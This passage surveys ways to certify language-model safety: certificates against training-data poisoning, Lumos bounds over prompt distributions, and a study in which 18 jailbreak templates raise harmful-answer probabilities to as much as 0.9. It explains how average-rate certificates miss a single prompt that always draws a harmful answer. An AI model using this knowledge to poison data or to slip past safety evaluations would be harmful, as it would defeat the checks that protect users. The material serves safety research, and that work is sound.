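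The results for chatbots were weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of each of three models on data from Anthropic that pairs helpful but possibly unsafe answers with harmless ones. They asked whether an attacker who changed nine examples could make the first token match the unsafe answer. They could rule this out for 55%, 26% and 39% of prompts, depending on the model. When they considered 100 prompts together, the share was 93% to 99%, because the attacker has to spread the same nine changes over all of them. The higher figure gives little assurance against an attacker who targets only one prompt.

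They also ran a real attack that altered 10% of the data. It succeeded 48.9% of the time against one of the models and 5.7% of the time against the vote among 20 copies. With that much altered data, every shard probably contained poisoned examples, so no certificate applied and the improvement is an experimental result.

In these certificates, an output counts as harmful only if it matches a listed text. For the chatbots, that text was the unsafe answer in the dataset, matched token by token, so each rewording needs its own check, as with VALID.

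### Certifying a distribution of prompts

Users type different prompts, so a bound for one prompt covers little of what a deployed model does. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, bounds the probability of bad behaviour when the prompt is drawn at random from a distribution. Lumos is a programming language for describing that distribution and testing a model on it.

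The description starts from a graph, a set of points with links between them. In one example, each point is a question that might elicit dangerous information, and links join questions with similar meanings. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues had designed this test for conversations. Lumos expresses it in about a dozen lines.

1. Draw a first question at random, then a linked one, then a third that is linked to the second and not yet used.
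2. Put the questions to the model one after another, each time including the conversation so far.
3. Have a judge decide whether all three answers are safe. This gives one observation, yes or no.
4. Repeat for n independent conversations and compute the Clopper-Pearson interval.

The judge is an outside program, such as a fixed classifier or another language model. It must treat every case separately and not change during the test, or the observations would not be independent draws from one distribution.

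Chaudhary and colleagues applied this to Qwen-VL, which reads images as well as text, in simulated driving situations. For right turns in the rain, they found with high confidence that it gave incorrect and unsafe answers at least 90% of the time. They also found, with 95% confidence, that the language model Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts. For this second result, they used *Beaver*, a verifier that searches the tree of possible answers. It gives a guaranteed bound on the model's whole output for each sampled prompt, so the statistical uncertainty comes only from sampling the prompts.

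Chaudhary and colleagues defend the statistical approach by arguing that, with so many possible inputs, attacks will always find some that make the model fail. If so, no one can prove that a model never fails, and the most one can certify is how often it fails over a realistic set of prompts. This is a sound reason to measure the failure rate, but the rate matters less when a user is trying to make the model fail.

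### When an attacker picks the prompt

| Work | Held fixed | Varies | Judge | If an attacker picks the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues | Model, prompt and sampling settings | The model's random choices | Word lists in the experiments; any yes-or-no judge in principle | The bound doesn't carry over to the new prompt |
| Gross and colleagues | Model, opening text and a length of 2 to 10 tokens | Random choices among the most probable tokens | Programs that score the text | The result doesn't carry over |
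| Ghitu and Wicker | Prompt and training method | A limited number of training examples | Match with a listed token or phrase | One can certify the new prompt too, but only against poisoning |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Model and distribution of prompts | The prompt drawn and the model's random choices | An outside program that must not change | The bound covers the average, not the chosen prompt |

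A certificate against poisoning can be computed for any prompt, including an attacker's. It limits how far altered training data can change the answer, but if a jailbreak works on models trained on clean data, the harmful answer will win the vote and be certified. Ghitu and Wicker list prompt-based attacks among the problems they leave open.

Lumos bounds an average over prompts, which can hide a prompt that always produces a harmful answer. Suppose a tester draws prompts from a list of 10,000, each equally likely. The model always refuses 9,999 of them and always complies with one, so its average rate of harm is 0.01%. In 3,000 draws, the tester has a 74% chance of never drawing the bad prompt. The tester then correctly reports that the model answers harmfully at most 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who finds the bad prompt gets a harmful answer every time.

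The average does limit each prompt's rate of harm. A prompt that makes up a share s of the draws can't have a rate above the average divided by s. In the example s is 0.01%, so an average of at most 0.1% allows any rate. To show that every prompt on the list stays below 1%, the tester would need an average below one in a million, which takes 3 million draws without harm to establish. That is feasible for a list of 10,000, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Prompts that aren't on the list have a share of zero, so the average doesn't limit their rates.

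*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that even innocent rewordings of a request can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Deliberate changes shift it more. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) extend the bounded tree of Gross and colleagues to harm, using a language model as the judge. For 100 harmful requests, they measured the probability that the next eight tokens lead into a harmful answer, keeping at most two tokens at each step. They then rewrote each request with 18 known jailbreak templates and recorded the worst result.

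| Model | Plain requests | Worst of 18 templates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 |

No model gave a harmful answer to a plain request when it always chose its most probable next token. The figures depend on the judge, which sees only the first eight tokens and so assesses how an answer begins more than what the full answer reveals. Kapoor and colleagues checked the figures on 30 of the requests. They sampled 100 full answers for each pairing of request and template and had a different classifier judge them. The rankings from the two methods agreed moderately well, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.73.

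On plain requests Mistral looks far worse than the Qwen models, but with the templates it looks better. Even the right-hand column understates what an attacker could achieve, because the search drops branches at every step and a template outside the 18 tested might work better than any of them.
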